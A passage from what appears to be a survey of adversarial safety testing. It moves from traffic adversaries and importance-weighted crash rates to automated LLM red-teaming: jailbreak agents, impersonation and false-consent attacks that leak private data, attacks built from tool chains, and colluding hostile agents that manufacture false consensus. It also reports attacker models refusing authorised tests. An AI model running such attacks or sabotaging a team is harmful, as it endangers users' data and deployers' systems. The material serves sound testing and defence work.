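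A crash may not be the target's fault even if the adversary obeyed the rules. In the cruise control test, the leading car only had to stay between a minimum speed close to zero and the speed limit, so it could brake hard for no reason. Testers also need to know whether the target could have avoided the crash. Warner and colleagues checked this by calculating how hard the truck would have had to brake. Of the nine collisions their generative model produced, four could have been avoided only by braking at more than 7 metres per second squared, which was beyond the truck's brakes. They blamed the planner for the other five. *Dynasto* (2026) moves the check into training by using a reward for collisions that accounts for whether the adversary's driving was plausible.

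### Reusing an adversary on other targets

Older testing tools usually search for a fixed sequence of moves that makes the target fail. The same moves may no longer cause a failure if the target starts a few metres further back. A policy reacts to what the target does, so it may also work in situations it did not train on. This could save a lot of retraining for a developer who changes the software every week.

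Most of Qin and colleagues' evidence for reuse comes from a grid game in which an adversary chases a fleeing target. They trained the adversary on a four-by-four grid against a target that moved two cells at a time. It caught the target from 68% of starting positions, compared with about 10% for adversaries that moved at random. Without retraining, it caught targets that moved one, three or four cells at a time from 68–73% of positions. On a ten-by-ten grid its success rate fell to 9%, which is far above a random adversary's 0.3% but too low to be much use to a tester.

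They also prove that an adversary can still work after its target changes. Suppose it makes the target violate its specification by a margin τ, and a new version of the target always stays within a distance ε of the old one. If ε is smaller than τ, the same adversary will make the new version fail too. The theorem is sound, but it covers only small changes, and a developer may not know ε for a real car.

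The driving tests were narrower because they changed the scenario but not the driving system. Qin and colleagues showed that their adversaries also caused failures from new starting speeds and distances. Warner and colleagues moved the cut-in point 5 metres either way, and their adversary caused a collision in all 100 runs of each variation. An adversary that transfers well is equally useful to someone who doesn't have permission to test the system.

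### From provoked crashes to a crash rate

The percentages so far are not real-world failure rates, because the adversaries deliberately made rare events common. Developers and regulators also want to know how often the target would fail if nobody interfered. A tester can estimate this with importance weighting if they know how probable each event is normally and how probable it was in the test.

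Take a manoeuvre that other drivers make in 1 run out of 10,000, such as a very late cut-in. A tester forces it in 1 run out of 10. It now occurs 1,000 times too often, so each crash that it causes should count as 0.0001 ÷ 0.1 = 0.001 of a crash. If 1,000 test runs produce 50 such crashes, the estimated crash rate is

$$\frac{50 \times 0.001}{1{,}000} = 0.00005 \text{ per run}$$

or one crash in 20,000 runs. The raw rate in the test was 5%, a thousand times higher.

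A direct calculation gives the same answer. About 100 of the 1,000 runs contained the manoeuvre, and half of those ended in a crash. The manoeuvre occurs once in 10,000 runs of ordinary traffic, so the probability of a crash is half of that, or 0.00005. The tester would have needed about a million runs of ordinary traffic to see 50 crashes. Either estimate would typically be off by around 14%, so the weighted test needs about one-thousandth as many runs for the same precision.

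In general, the weight of a run *x* is its natural probability divided by its probability in the test, and the estimate averages the weights of the runs that crashed:

$$W(x) = \frac{P(x)}{q(x)}, \qquad \hat{P}(\text{crash}) = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}[\text{crash}_i]\; W(x_i)$$

Here *n* is the number of runs, and the indicator **1** equals 1 for a crash and 0 otherwise. When other drivers decide at every step, a run's weight is the product of the weights of all their decisions. Two forced manoeuvres like the one above would give a crash a weight of 0.001 × 0.001, or one millionth.

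The estimate is unbiased, meaning correct on average, only if every natural event that can end in a crash has some chance of occurring in the test. An adversary that always uses the same attack breaks this condition, because the other ways of crashing never occur in the test and weighting cannot account for them. For the same reason, an adversary trained purely to win is poorly suited to measuring how often a target fails.

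Even a correct test can give an erratic estimate. In the example, runs without the forced manoeuvre make up 90% of the test but 99.99% of ordinary traffic, so a crash in one of them has a weight of about 1.11. One such crash among the 1,000 runs would raise the estimate from 0.00005 to about 0.00116, more than twenty times higher. A good test therefore has to make important crashes common enough among its runs, and the tester has to report how uncertain the result is. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) proposes an estimator whose error has a guaranteed bound, at a stated level of confidence, after a finite number of runs.

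### Adversarial traffic in simulation and on test tracks

*Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, *Nature*, 2023) is the best-known application of this idea to driving. Human drivers in the United States crash about 1.9 times per million miles, so a test in ordinary traffic could need hundreds of millions of miles to show that an autonomous car drives as safely as they do. Feng and colleagues built simulated traffic from recordings of real drivers and trained an adversary to interfere with that traffic as little as possible. At any moment, the adversary controls only the most critical nearby car, by setting the probability that this car makes a dangerous manoeuvre, while all the other cars drive naturally.

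Crashes are so rare in ordinary driving that a standard reinforcement learner has almost nothing to learn from. Feng and colleagues therefore deleted the uneventful moments from the training data and joined the critical ones together. In their basic experiment, on 400 metres of two-lane highway, this removed 99.78% of time steps.

Their reward is also unusual because it penalizes the adversary for crashes. A run without a crash scores zero, and a crash scores below zero, with a larger penalty if its weight is large. Heavily weighted crashes make an estimate erratic, so the adversary learns to provoke likely kinds of crash often enough that each has a small weight. In one experiment, the adversary learned from runs it had steered itself. Crashes became much more frequent during training, but the finished test underestimated the true crash rate. The researchers avoided this by collecting the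 training runs with a separate, fixed policy.

To check the method, they ran about 234 million simulated trips in natural traffic and 3.15 million with the adversary. The crash rate was 1.58 × 10⁻⁷ per trip in natural traffic and 3.21 × 10⁻³ with the adversary, about 20,000 times higher. After weighting, the two rates agreed within the precision of the test. They also agreed for separate types of crash and levels of severity, but this is a weaker check than it seems, because the natural rate implies only about 37 crashes to divide among the types.

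Feng and colleagues then tested a real car, a Lincoln fitted with the open-source driving system Autoware, on a highway track and an urban track. Software simulated the surrounding traffic and added it to what the car perceived, so the car could "crash" without hitting anything. The table gives the number of tests needed to estimate the crash rate to within 30%.

| Setting | Natural traffic | With the adversary | Speed-up |
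|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated two-lane highway, 400 m | 190 million | 91,000 | 2,100 times |
| Simulated three-lane highway, 25 km | 1.7 million | 1,800 | 940 times |
| Simulated roundabout | 8.9 million | 3,760 | 2,370 times |
| Real car, highway track | 25 million | 156 | 160,000 times |
| Real car, urban track | 21 million | 117 | 180,000 times |

The track results are the most striking and the hardest to verify. Nobody could drive 25 million track tests, so the figures for natural traffic there must be calculations, and there is no independent count of crashes to check the estimate against. The simulated results have a firmer basis. The researchers also tested a second driving model in simulation, using the same adversary without retraining. The estimate was again accurate and about 1,000 times faster to reach. This is better evidence for reusing adversaries in driving than Qin and colleagues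 had.

Feng and colleagues call their estimate "unbiased" in the limited sense that it matches, on average, what the same car would do in their simulated natural traffic. If that traffic differs from traffic on real roads, the estimate will contain the same error, and adding more runs won't remove it. The simulation varied the surrounding vehicles and the shape of the road but left out factors such as weather, which the researchers say would take more large-scale data to include.

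Later work has focused on this weak point. The traffic model in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) reproduces realistic crash rates and a realistic mix of crash types before any adversary is added. *TeraSim* (2025) uses records of real accidents to set how often various hazards appear. It reports the same range of speed-ups, a thousand to a hundred thousand times, but cites earlier papers for the explanation, so the figure may not be new evidence.

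### When natural behaviour is unknown

Warner and colleagues had no measurements of the truck's real sensor noise, which are expensive to obtain and differ between devices, so they assumed a noise model in which errors grow with distance and treated it as an upper limit. A sensor that stays within the limit should then be at least as safe as the one in the test. This is a sensible way to write a safety requirement, but it assumes that smaller errors are always less dangerous. A small error that persists in one direction for several seconds could be worse than a large one that keeps changing. Their collision percentages also do not estimate how often such trucks crash.

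The gap is much wider for most agents built on language models. For example, an office assistant reads emails, web pages and messages from other agents, and its developer can build an adversary that writes hostile ones. The developer can count how often the assistant fails and can often calculate how likely the adversary was to write each message, but doesn't know *P*, the probability that such a message would arrive in ordinary use.

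Without knowing how often the forced event occurs naturally, the 50 failures in the worked example are consistent with very different failure rates. If the event naturally occurs once in 1,000 runs, the failure rate is 0.0005. If it occurs once in a million, the rate is 0.0000005. The test results are identical in both cases, and more testing would not narrow the range, because the test forces the event and so cannot measure its natural frequency.

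Driving has a fairly stable *P*, since millions of people drive in similar ways and few of them are trying to cause a crash. People who send hostile messages choose ones that work, so an attack that nobody used last month may be widespread a week after someone publishes it. Even a complete record of past messages would therefore be a poor guide to future ones. Such records are more useful for accidental failures, such as those caused by an ambiguous request or a badly formatted file, because their frequencies should change more slowly.

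A developer can still report a conditional result, such as that the assistant fails in 30% of attempts when given this kind of message. If the developer also states an assumption, for instance that at most one message in 10,000 is of this kind, the result gives an upper limit on how often such messages cause failures. Warner and colleagues treat sensor noise in the same way. The limit is only as reliable as the assumption, but readers can see the assumption and dispute it.

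Quality-diversity search does not require knowing how likely situations are to occur naturally, so it is easier to apply to language models. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (Samvelyan, 2024) replaces the football positions with prompts. This method, called Rainbow Teaming, has helped to test and strengthen Meta's Llama 3 models. Prompts cannot be varied by randomly shifting coordinates, so another language model rewrites them.

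## Language models as automatic attackers

A language model that can rewrite prompts for a quality-diversity search can also run a whole attack by choosing an approach, writing a message, reading the target's answer and trying again. It usually needs far fewer attempts than the adversaries that learned to play Go or block a runner, because its training data already covered persuasion, office routines and software.

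### The attack loop

Suppose a tester wants to know whether an office assistant will give a customer's bank details to someone who has no right to them. A typical attack goes through these steps:

1. The tester gives the attacker a goal, which here is to obtain the bank details.
2. The attacker chooses a strategy, such as claiming that the matter is urgent. It may pick one from a list or invent its own.
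3. It writes a message to the assistant, or plants text in a document that the assistant will read.
4. The assistant replies or uses a tool. It might refuse, ask for proof of identity or send an email.
5. A judge scores the result.
6. The software saves the attempt, the assistant's reaction and the score.
7. The attacker reads this record and makes its next attempt, until the judge reports a success or the budget runs out.

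In symbols, the attacker *A* produces message number *i* + 1 from the goal *g* and the record so far:

$$m_{i+1} = A\big(g,\ (m_1, y_1, s_1), \ldots, (m_i, y_i, s_i)\big)$$

Here $m_i$ is an earlier message, $y_i$ is what the target did in response, and $s_i$ is the judge's score. Without the record, the attacker would start over each time.

In *SIRAJ*, Zhou, Elgohary and colleagues (2025) measured how much each part of the record of earlier attempts helps an attacker. Their attacker, DeepSeek-R1, had three attempts at each test case that an agent running on GPT-5-mini had initially refused. When the attempts were independent, the attacker overcame 34.2% of the refusals. This rose to 37.8% when it could see its earlier attempts and knew they had failed. Most of the gain came from also showing it what the agent had done, which raised the rate to 45.6%.

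The earliest automatic attackers did not use the target's answers to revise their prompts. *ProofAgent Harness* (Bousetouane, 2026) credits Perez and colleagues with showing in 2022 that one language model can write test cases that expose harmful behaviour in another. Their method generated many prompts and kept the ones that worked. In 2023 Chao and colleagues introduced PAIR (Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement), in which the attacker revises its prompt after reading the target's answer. PAIR needs only black-box access, but the target sees each new prompt without the earlier ones, so the attacker cannot build trust over a conversation. Later methods removed this restriction, including Crescendo, which starts with harmless questions and escalates gradually.

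### Four reasoning models against nine targets

A reasoning model is a language model that works through a problem in intermediate text before it answers. The target cannot see this text, so an attacker can use it to plan. In *Large reasoning models are autonomous jailbreak agents* (*Nature Communications*, 2026), Hagendorff, Derner and Oliver tested whether ordinary reasoning models could jailbreak other models, meaning get them to produce material their safety training should make them refuse.

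The four attackers were DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Grok 3 Mini and Qwen3 235B. Each received a harmful request as its goal, along with advice on dealing with refusals and a list of persuasive strategies. It then talked to a target for ten turns without human help. The researchers tested nine targets with 70 requests on subjects such as cybercrime and weapons, which gave 2,520 conversations and 25,200 replies. Three language models scored every reply from 0 to 5, with 5 reserved for guidance detailed enough for a layperson to follow.

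Hagendorff and colleagues report an overall success rate of 97.14%, meaning that 68 of the 70 requests received the top score at least once across the 36 pairings of attacker and target, not that 97% of the attacks worked. If every conversation had independently had a 10% chance of success, the expected figure would have been 1 − 0.9³⁶, or 97.7%. Real conversations differ in difficulty and are not independent, but the calculation shows that modest individual rates can produce a figure this high.

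Among the attackers, DeepSeek-R1 obtained a top-scoring reply from at least one target for 90% of the requests, compared with 13% for Qwen3. Among the targets, across all four attackers combined, DeepSeek-V3 gave such a reply to 90% of the requests, GPT-4o to 61%, and Claude 4 Sonnet to 3%, or two requests. Individual replies seldom reached the top score, with shares ranging from 2.3% for drugs to 7.9% for cybercrime.

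Two control experiments help explain the result. When the researchers put the 70 requests directly to the targets, even the most compliant target gave a top-scoring answer to only about 4% of them, so the conversations clearly made a difference. They then used DeepSeek-V3, which is not a reasoning model, as the attacker on a random subset of requests, and only 4 of 900 replies received the top score. Hagendorff and colleagues concluded that advanced reasoning is essential.

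That conclusion is too strong for a comparison with one non-reasoning model. Reasoning ability may help an attacker, but it is not enough to make one effective. Replies to DeepSeek-V3, the non-reasoning model, had an average harm score of 0.885, well below the 1.845 for DeepSeek-R1 but above the 0.55 for Qwen3, a reasoning model. Qwen3 often revealed its tactics to the target, and sometimes it confused its role and tried to prevent the jailbreak.

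The attackers also depended on people more than the word "autonomous" suggests. They failed when their instructions were only a brief order to jailbreak the target. The researchers had suggested most of the attackers' strategies, such as flattery or presenting a request as research. The study supports the narrower but still worrying claim that one well-written set of instructions can turn a widely available model into a usable attacker.

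As a simple defence, Hagendorff and colleagues also added a fixed reminder to every incoming message, telling the target to refuse if the conversation had become harmful. Against DeepSeek-R1, only 5 of 900 messages then produced a top-scoring reply. They did not measure how many legitimate requests the reminder would block.

### Searching for better instructions

Because an attacker's instructions strongly affect its success, a tester can search for better ones. In *Searching for Privacy Risks in LLM Agents via Simulation*, Zhang and Yang (2025) searched for better instructions for both the attacker and the defender in a privacy test. The defender is a simulated agent that holds sensitive information about a person, and the attacker is another that tries to get it through mock versions of services such as Gmail and Messenger. A third agent represents the person concerned. The instructions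 given to the attacker and defender serve as the attack and the defence.

Their main measure, leak velocity, gives a higher score to information that leaks sooner:

$$s = \frac{1}{K} \sum_{i=1}^{K} \left(1 - \frac{\log l_i}{\log (l_i + 1)}\right)$$

*K* is the number of sensitive items, and $l_i$ is the number of actions the defender has taken when item *i* leaks. An item scores 1 if it leaks in the defender's first action, 0.37 in the second, 0.21 in the third, and 0 if it never leaks. A leak velocity of 76% therefore does not mean that 76% of conversations had a leak. In Zhang and Yang's first experiments, the share of conversations with a leak was typically five to ten points higher than the velocity.

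To improve an attack, another language model reads earlier conversations and rewrites the attacker's instructions. Thirty copies of this search run in parallel. At each of ten steps, every copy tries one new set of instructions in a single conversation. The software then tests the most successful set ten more times to check that it did not succeed by luck. If that set beats all earlier attacks, the software shares the best conversations with every copy. The full search takes 400 conversations for each privacy scenario.

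The copies share their discoveries only when one of them finds a new best attack. When Zhang and Yang had them share at every step, the results got worse because every copy worked from the same examples and the attacks became less varied. Quality-diversity search uses its grid to address the same problem.

Zhang and Yang alternated between improving the attack against a fixed defence and improving the defence against the new attack. They chose five scenarios for this search because the basic attack caused very little leakage in them. They then tested the results on 100 other scenarios, for which a language model adapted the attacks it had seen.

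| Attack | Defence | Leak velocity, 5 search scenarios | Leak velocity, 100 new scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct request | General privacy instructions | 3.4% | 31.2% |
| False claims of consent, with urgency | General privacy instructions | 76.0% | 49.4% |
| False claims of consent, with urgency | Confirm consent with the person concerned | 2.5% | 6.5% |
| Impersonating the person concerned | Confirm consent with the person concerned | 42.2% | 17.6% |
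| Impersonating the person concerned | Verify identity at every step | 7.1% | 2.9% |

In the impersonation attack that the search found, the attacker sends a message from its own account that claims to come from the person concerned, and the defending agent accepts it as consent. Zhang and Yang think this would never fool a human. The attack worked because the first improved defence, from the previous round, told the agent to look for a confirmation but not to check who had sent it.

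The increase from 3.4% to 76% exaggerates what a search usually gains, because the five scenarios started with almost no leaks. On the 100 new scenarios, the equivalent increase was from 31.2% to 49.4%. That test may understate the danger, because nobody ran a separate search on each scenario. When the model that adapted the impersonation attack also received examples of its most successful adaptations, the leak velocity rose from 17.6% to 32.4%.

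The attacks and defences were also partly specific to GPT-4.1 mini, the model Zhang and Yang used. Impersonation reached only 6.8% when the defender was the larger GPT-4.1. The final defence barely helped GPT-4.1 nano, the smallest of the family, probably because that model could not follow such detailed instructions.

In the tests with basic instructions, a stronger model helped the defender much more than the attacker. Replacing GPT-4.1 mini with GPT-4.1 as the attacker raised the leak velocity only from 31.2% to 33.0%, while the same change for the defender cut it to 16.5%. This counts against the broader worry of Hagendorff and colleagues that more capable models will erode the safeguards of others, though the tasks are very different. No attack on GPT-4.1 succeeded in the first few steps of the search, but later steps found serious leaks, so a tester who stopped early would have wrongly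 concluded that the agent was safe.

Zhang and Yang found no third attack that increased the leaks further. This is encouraging, but a stronger attack may still exist. They also tried impersonation on an agent running GPT-5.1 in a real browser with a live Outlook account. It succeeded in three of five trials, so the weakness exists outside the simulation, but five trials are too few to estimate how often it occurs.

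### Training a small attacker

Searching over instructions leaves the attacking model unchanged, but reinforcement learning can train the model itself, with the judge's score as the reward. The survey *Jailbreaking and Mitigation of Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2024) describes "investigator agents" trained this way, some with only a billion parameters, that can jailbreak much larger models.

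Zhou and colleagues used distillation, training a small model to imitate a large one, because large attackers are slow and expensive for testing agents that use tools. GPT-5 first wrote plain test cases, each specifying a harm, such as leaking a password, and the tool calls that would lead to it. The danger could come from the user's request or from something in the environment, such as an email. The attacker then had to disguise each test case so that the agent would no longer refuse it, without changing the harm or the intent.

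The large attacker was DeepSeek-R1, with 671 billion parameters, and the small one was Qwen3-8B, with 8 billion. DeepSeek-R1 attacked simulated agents running on GPT-5-mini, and the researchers kept its successful attempts as training examples. Its reasoning was long and repetitive, so they had it organize its reasoning under four headings: what the test case involves, why earlier attempts failed, which strategies to use now, and how to apply them. This cut the average example from about 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words) to about 1,500.

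The small model learned to imitate 1,950 such examples. It then practised against GPT-5-mini by reinforcement learning, with the reward

$$R = R_{\text{success}} + 0.5\,R_{\text{faithful}} + R_{\text{format}} + 0.5\,R_{\text{structure}}$$

$R_{\text{success}}$ is 1 if the judge counts the attack as successful and 0 otherwise. $R_{\text{faithful}}$ is at most 0.8 and depends on how closely the attack follows the original test case. The last two terms are worth 0.5 each, one for following the required layout and one for using the four headings.

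These weights could reward the attacker for turning a hard test into an easy one. A faithful attack that fails earns 0.4 + 0.5 + 0.25 = 1.15, while an attack that abandons the original test case earns 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 = 1.75 if the judge still counts it as a success. The rule penalties that Qin and colleagues used for traffic adversaries did not have this loophole.

Before training, the small model overcame an average of 25% of refusals within three attempts across five versions of the target agents. After training, it overcame 51%, compared with 45% for DeepSeek-R1. Most of this advantage came from the four headings, as DeepSeek-R1 also reached 51% when it used them. DeepSeek-R1 still did better against agents whose tools were all new to the small model, although Zhou and colleagues present the overall result as the small model surpassing the large one.

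A tie is still impressive for a model with about one-eightieth as many parameters. The small attacker also wrote only about a third as much text per test case. Its attacks led the agents through varied sequences of tool calls, so it was not just repeating a single trick, which would have made the attacks less useful as training data for a target. Anyone who obtains such a model can run thousands of attacks cheaply, with or without permission.

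### Building attacks from the target's tools

The attackers described so far start from a harm that someone has already thought of. An assistant connected to dozens of services can also cause harm by combining them in ways nobody anticipated. A language model asked to list dangerous combinations tends to suggest familiar ones.

Jung, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *X-AgentRed*, instead derive the combinations from the tools. For each tool, a language model records what the tool needs before it can run, what it changes, and what harm that change could contribute to. A file-sharing tool, for example, needs an existing document and an account with permission to share it. It gives someone access to the document, which could expose private information.

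The software then links one tool to another if the first can supply something the second needs, so it links a tool that creates documents to the file-sharing tool. Jung and colleagues mapped 914 tools from 30 simulated services this way. The map has 29,367 links, or about 32 per tool.

To generate an attack, the software starts from a tool that could cause a chosen harm and works backwards, at each step picking a tool that leads to the current one. A typical path has eight or nine steps. A language model turns the path into a scenario with an innocent request from the user and a hidden problem in the environment, such as a planted instruction. If the scenario causes harm, the software makes variants by swapping the less important tools. If the agent gets stuck partway, the software corrects the map and rebuilds the earlier steps.

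Jung and colleagues tested four recent models with 250 scenarios each. A scenario counted as harmful only if two judges agreed that real harm had occurred, that its cause was plausible and that the user's requests had stayed innocent. The share of harmful scenarios ranged from 7.6% for Claude Opus 4.8 to 31.6% for GLM-5.2 and averaged 19.2%. STAC, an earlier method in which a language model proposes the chains of tools, averaged 10.5%, and another, TRACE, averaged 2.7%. The new method's scenarios also led the agents to use about 42% of the available tools, compared with 14% for STAC and 24% for TRACE.

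The wider coverage probably matters more to a tester than the higher rate, because it includes combinations that the other methods missed. The evidence that the method improves with experience is weaker. Variants of successful scenarios caused harm 27.7% of the time, compared with 18.0% for scenarios from new random paths, but the overall rate did not rise steadily over five rounds. Against Claude Opus 4.8, it fell from 10% to 6%.

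Each test ran only once and used no real services. Claude Opus 4.8 wrote the attacks, simulated the tools' responses and served as one of the four targets. It had the lowest rate under all three methods. Because it also generated the attacks for the two earlier methods, the experiment cannot show whether it is safer or just bad at attacking itself.

### Fast tests and reluctant attackers

Automation also speeds up the work around an attack, such as choosing methods, running them and writing reports. *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (Dheekonda, Pearce and Landers, 2026) describes an agent from the security company Dreadnode that does this from instructions in ordinary language. In the paper's case study, one operator gave the agent 68 harmful or discriminatory goals to test on Meta's Llama Scout. It ran 674 attacks in about three hours without anyone having to write code.

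The detailed results support a lower success rate than the reported 85%. The judge classed 401 attacks (59.5%) as full jailbreaks, 20 as partial ones and 253 as refusals. The 85% corresponds to 573 "findings", so about 152 of these appear to be refusals. Exactly 152 findings had the lowest severity rating, which suggests that the software counted slightly risky refusals as successes. Each attack averaged between 11 and 12 attempts, so neither percentage is the chance that a single message works.

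Llama Scout is a mid-sized open model released in April 2025, and Help Net Security's *AI red teaming agents change how LLMs get tested* points out that a result for such a model reveals little about the leading ones. A full assessment would take days, and nobody has formally compared the agent with human experts. Dheekonda told Help Net Security that skilled people are still better at long-term reasoning and at manipulation that depends heavily on context. He also confirmed that Dreadnode had not coordinated disclosure with Meta before publishing.

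Attacker models with strong safety training refused to build tests on sensitive subjects such as self-harm, even for an operator with permission. Dreadnode therefore used a Kimi model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI for the attacks, and had the same model judge the results. A model that judges its own attacks may overrate them, although operators can review and correct its verdicts.

Hagendorff and colleagues saw similar behaviour in DeepSeek-R1, which sometimes withdrew on ethical grounds once it recognised that a jailbreak had succeeded. This can distort a test. If an attacker model refuses to write anything about biological weapons, the target will have no recorded failures on that subject and may look safe even though nobody has tested it. Testers should therefore count the attacker's refusals separately from the target's. A malicious user can switch to an attacker model that complies.

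### How to read a success rate

A success rate has little meaning without the number of attempts behind it. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability *p*, the probability of at least one success in *n* attempts is

$$1 - (1 - p)^n$$

A target that resists 98% of attempts is not safe from an attacker who can keep trying. If the attempts are independent, the probability that at least one of 100 succeeds is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87%. An attacker needs only 35 attempts to have an even chance of success.

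The formula assumes the attempts are independent, which they often are not. Suppose 2% of harmful requests always get through and the other 98% never do. The average is again 2% per attempt, but repeating one request 100 times still gives only a 2% chance of success. Real targets probably fall between these cases. An attacker that learns from its failures could do better than the formula predicts, since its later attempts would be more likely to succeed than its first. Testers can show how much repetition helps by reporting how the success rate for each request grows with the number of attempts.

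The percentage also depends on which cases the tester includes. Zhou and colleagues give two figures for their small attacker against GPT-5-mini. It overcame 49.7% of refusals, but the agent behaved unsafely in 74.7% of all test cases, because many needed no disguise at all. If *u* is the share of undisguised cases that already succeeded, then

$$0.747 = u + (1 - u) \times 0.497$$

which gives *u* ≈ 0.50. The agent failed about half of the plain test cases before the attacker did anything. The 49.7% measures the attacker's skill, while the 74.7% is closer to what a developer needs to know about the agent.

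Judges also make mistakes, which matter most when real successes are rare. Suppose 20 of 1,000 attempts succeed. If the judge correctly passes 18 of these (90%) but also wrongly passes 49 of the 980 failures (5%), it reports 67 successes. The reported success rate is then 6.7% instead of 2%, and nearly three-quarters of the reported successes are false.

This judge would look accurate in an ordinary check because it judges 949 of the 1,000 attempts correctly. Zhou and colleagues found that their judge agreed with people in 94% of cases. That was probably good enough for their test, where about half of the attempts succeeded, but the same agreement could be useless in a test for rare failures.

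A tester who knows the judge's error rates can correct for them. If *r* is the reported rate, *c* the share of real successes that the judge catches and *f* the share of failures that it wrongly passes, the true rate is

$$p = \frac{r - f}{c - f} = \frac{0.067 - 0.05}{0.90 - 0.05} = 0.02$$

When successes are rare, a small error in *f* changes the corrected estimate a lot. If the tester put *f* at 6% instead of 5%, the estimate would fall from 2% to about 0.8%. Measuring *f* that precisely would require people to check thousands of failed attempts, but the studies here checked 100 or 200 examples each.

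A second judge can help if both judges must agree that an attack succeeded. If two judges have these error rates and make their mistakes independently, both will pass about 16 of the 20 real successes but only two or three of the 980 failures. If a pass from either judge is enough, about 115 attacks will be counted as successes, most of them wrongly. Two language models are likely to share some mistakes, so requiring agreement will help less than these figures suggest.

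Jung and colleagues counted a scenario as harmful only when both of their judges agreed. They report that accepting either judge's verdict would have raised the rate by 15 to 30 percentage points, a large difference given that the average rate was 19.2%. They also inspected all 192 scenarios that both judges had called harmful and found no sign that the attacker had gamed the judges. This check is useful, but it cannot reveal harm that one of the judges missed.

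The more attempts an attacker makes, the more likely the judge is to report a false success. Suppose a target is perfectly secure, but the judge wrongly marks 5% of attempts as successful. If these errors are independent, an attacker that makes 100 attempts will get at least one false success with probability 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or more than 99%. A loop that stops at the first reported success will then record a vulnerability that does not exist. Attackers that train on the judge's score can also learn to produce outputs that the judge tends to misread. A person should therefore check reported successes, or the tester should repeat them with a different judge.

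Some harms are much easier to judge than others. Zhang and Yang's judge only had to decide whether an agent's action contained a particular piece of information, and its decisions matched people's on 98.5% of 200 actions. The judges in the *Nature Communications* study had to decide whether instructions were detailed enough for a layperson to carry out. On a sample of 100 replies, their average scores closely matched the researchers', but the three judges agreed only moderately on the exact score. The researchers did not check whether all the instructions would work.

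### The software around the attacker

An automatic attacker combines a model with surrounding software, often called a harness, that controls what the model can see, how many attempts it gets and which earlier results are kept available to it. Underhill's *AI Agent Harnesses Can Change Red Teaming Results* (2026) reports research by the security company Lasso in which the harness influenced the results as much as the model did. Bousetouane similarly found that a small model run locally could put serious pressure on agents built on leading models if it had a library of prepared traps and a full testing system. He adds that subtle cases still require comparison with a larger model.

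Both sources have a commercial interest in testing software, but the academic experiments support the same conclusion. Showing DeepSeek-R1 what the target had done raised its success rate by about eight points with no change to the model. When Zhang and Yang ran 30 searches in parallel and shared the best results among them, they found leaks that a single search missed. The reasoning models in the *Nature Communications* study failed completely when given only a one-line instruction.

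A test result therefore applies to a particular combination of model, instructions, software and budget. A developer who reports only that an agent "resisted attacks by GPT-5" leaves out much of what determined the result. An attacker using the same model with better software might succeed.

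## One hostile member in a team of agents

Unlike most of the attackers described so far, a hostile member works inside a team, where the other agents expect its help and build on its output. It may come from another company that supplies agents to the team, or an attacker may take over an honest member through prompt injection. Attackers can also alter the messages between members that are all honest, or plant text that spreads from agent to agent.

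Take a team of agents that writes and approves payment software. A hostile member could have any of four aims:

- A wrong joint answer: the team votes to release a version that it should have rejected.
- Faulty work that others build on: one agent writes a function that rounds amounts wrongly, and the rest of the program relies on it.
- Delay: the team keeps arguing and misses its deadline.
- Loss of trust between honest members: the team stops listening to its most careful reviewer.

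No single defence covers all four. A program that checks facts, for example, does nothing about a member that only stalls.

### What one vote costs

Suppose five agents answer a yes-or-no question by majority vote. Each is right 80% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. The group is right when at least three of them are:

$$\sum_{k=3}^{5} \binom{5}{k}\, 0.8^{k}\, 0.2^{5-k} = 0.205 + 0.410 + 0.328 \approx 0.94$$

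If one member always votes wrong, the majority is right only when at least three of the four honest members are right, which has probability 4 × 0.8³ × 0.2 + 0.8⁴ ≈ 0.82. If two members always vote wrong, all three honest members must be right, and the probability falls to 0.8³ ≈ 0.51.

A hostile member can also mislead the others by arguing. If this cuts their accuracy from 80% to 70%, the group is right with probability 4 × 0.7³ × 0.3 + 0.7⁴ ≈ 0.65.

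| Team | How often the group is right |
|---|---|
| Five honest members | 94% |
| Four honest members, one silent, ties settled by a coin | 90% |
| Four honest members, one always wrong | 82% |
| Four honest members misled to 70% accuracy, one always wrong | 65% |
| Three honest members, two always wrong | 51% |

The hostile member's vote lowers the group's score by 12 points, and its persuasion lowers it by another 17. The row with the silent member shows that just under 5 of the 12 points come from losing a useful fifth vote rather than from sabotage. This distinction also mattered for the minority-influence attacks on teams in games.

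Agents that run on the same model tend to make the same mistakes, so assuming independence is optimistic. In the extreme case, the honest members always vote alike. The group is then right 80% of the time, and only persuasion can change the result, because one or two hostile votes are not enough. Persuasion therefore probably accounts for an even larger share of the damage in real teams than in the table.

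### Hostile members that work together

*Defending LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems Against Cooperative Attacks with Sentence-Level Rectification* (Luo, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested teams of five agents, two of them hostile. The agents discussed multiple-choice questions for three rounds and then voted. The hostile agents argued for a particular wrong answer.

In the cooperative version of the attack, each hostile member reads its ally's argument from the previous round, and a language model rates how persuasive it was. If the argument was strong, the member endorses it, so that two agents seem to have reached the same conclusion. If it was weak, the member offers a new one.

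Across three models and three sets of questions, the teams answered 35.7% of questions correctly when the attackers worked separately and 30.3% when they cooperated. The effect varied a lot between models. On general-knowledge questions, cooperation between attackers lowered accuracy from 53.5% to 39.3% for GPT-5-Nano teams, but only from 73.8% to 72.0% for Qwen-Plus teams.

The Qwen-Plus teams also did worse after each round of discussion. Both hostile votes were present from the first round, so the later losses must have come from honest agents changing their minds.

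*GroupGuard* (Tao, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) studied a similar attack, "false consensus", in which hostile members keep endorsing one another and question anyone who disagrees. It too used two hostile members in a team of five. With DeepSeek-V3.1, the team got 32% of questions wrong when the two spread false claims separately and 46% when they colluded. With the larger of two Qwen3 models, the figures were 47% and 54%.

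Luo and colleagues later ran this attack on their own teams, where it succeeded only about 3 percentage points more often than separate attackers. The team's layout may explain part of the difference. In Tao's main experiments, every agent could read every other agent's messages, so all the honest members saw the apparent agreement. Luo's agents exchanged messages only with their neighbours in a branching network.

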